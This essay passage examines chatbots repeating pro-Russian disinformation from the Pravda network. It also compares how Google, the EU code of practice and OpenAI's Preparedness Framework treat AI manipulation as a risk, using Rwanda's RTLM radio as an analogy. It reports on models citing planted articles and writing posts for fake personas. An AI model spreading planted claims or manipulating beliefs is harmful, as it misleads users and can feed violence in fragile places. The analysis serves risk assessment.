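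Estimates of how often chatbots repeat pro-Russian disinformation differ widely. In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, asked ten chatbots about false claims from a network of pro-Russian sites called Pravda. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33 percent of answers. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots and found disinformation in only 5 percent of answers. They concluded that chatbots cite such sites mainly when reliable ones have published little on the subject.

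If they are right, the problem should be worst for local rumours in languages with few news sites. A chatbot could be accurate about an American election but unreliable about an attack on a village in eastern Congo. Asking a second assistant might not help, because both could rely on the same planted article. A user might count the two assistants as independent sources, like the farmer who hears one lie from two stations.

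### Is manipulation a severe risk?

AI companies disagree about whether to treat persuasion like weapons and cyber attacks. Google added "harmful manipulation" to its frontier safety framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, in September 2025. The current version dates from April 2026, and Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, found no newer one in late September. Google was still assessing its models for manipulation in October, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

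Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations through their interactions with people, if severe harm could reasonably follow. Google calls the threshold exploratory and argues against very costly security for such models, because it expects the harm to develop relatively slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

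The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that companies must assess in their most capable models. The concern is that AI could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, and so undermine democracy and fundamental rights. The other three risks are weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, also includes persuasion and manipulation among its seven areas of risk.

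OpenAI took the opposite course in April 2025, when it dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. Under the first version of the framework, it had rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk for persuasion in 2024. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse. But it also signed the EU code, so it still has to assess manipulation for the European market.

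The revised framework tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable and severe, if AI makes something newly possible, and if the damage would be immediate or irreversible. Severe means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If RTLM caused around a tenth of the violence, propaganda can clearly meet that standard, although the true figure may be close to zero. Deaths also count as irreversible damage. The requirement that AI make something newly possible is harder to meet, because Rwanda's extremists could already broadcast their propaganda with two radio transmitters.

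Under OpenAI's test, it also matters whether AI lets people cause harm who previously lacked the means. So far, AI campaigns have not given a small group anything like RTLM's influence, which came partly from government backing. This history supports OpenAI's position on this point. Evidence that fake personas can coordinate violence without a government's help would support Google's and the EU's.

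Google's argument that manipulation works slowly fits a stable country better than one close to mass violence. Most of the killing in Rwanda took only a month, and Rwandans had few of the social defences that Google relies on. The same model could therefore need much stricter controls in one country than in another, and a single global threshold cannot allow for that difference.

A test of how well a model persuades people in conversation would also miss much of what made radio dangerous. A model could score below Google's threshold and still write posts for a thousand fake townspeople or announce that killers would go unpunished. A company that investigates misuse could catch such a campaign while it was still small, if the campaign ran on the company's own service and the company understood the local language and politics well enough to recognise it.
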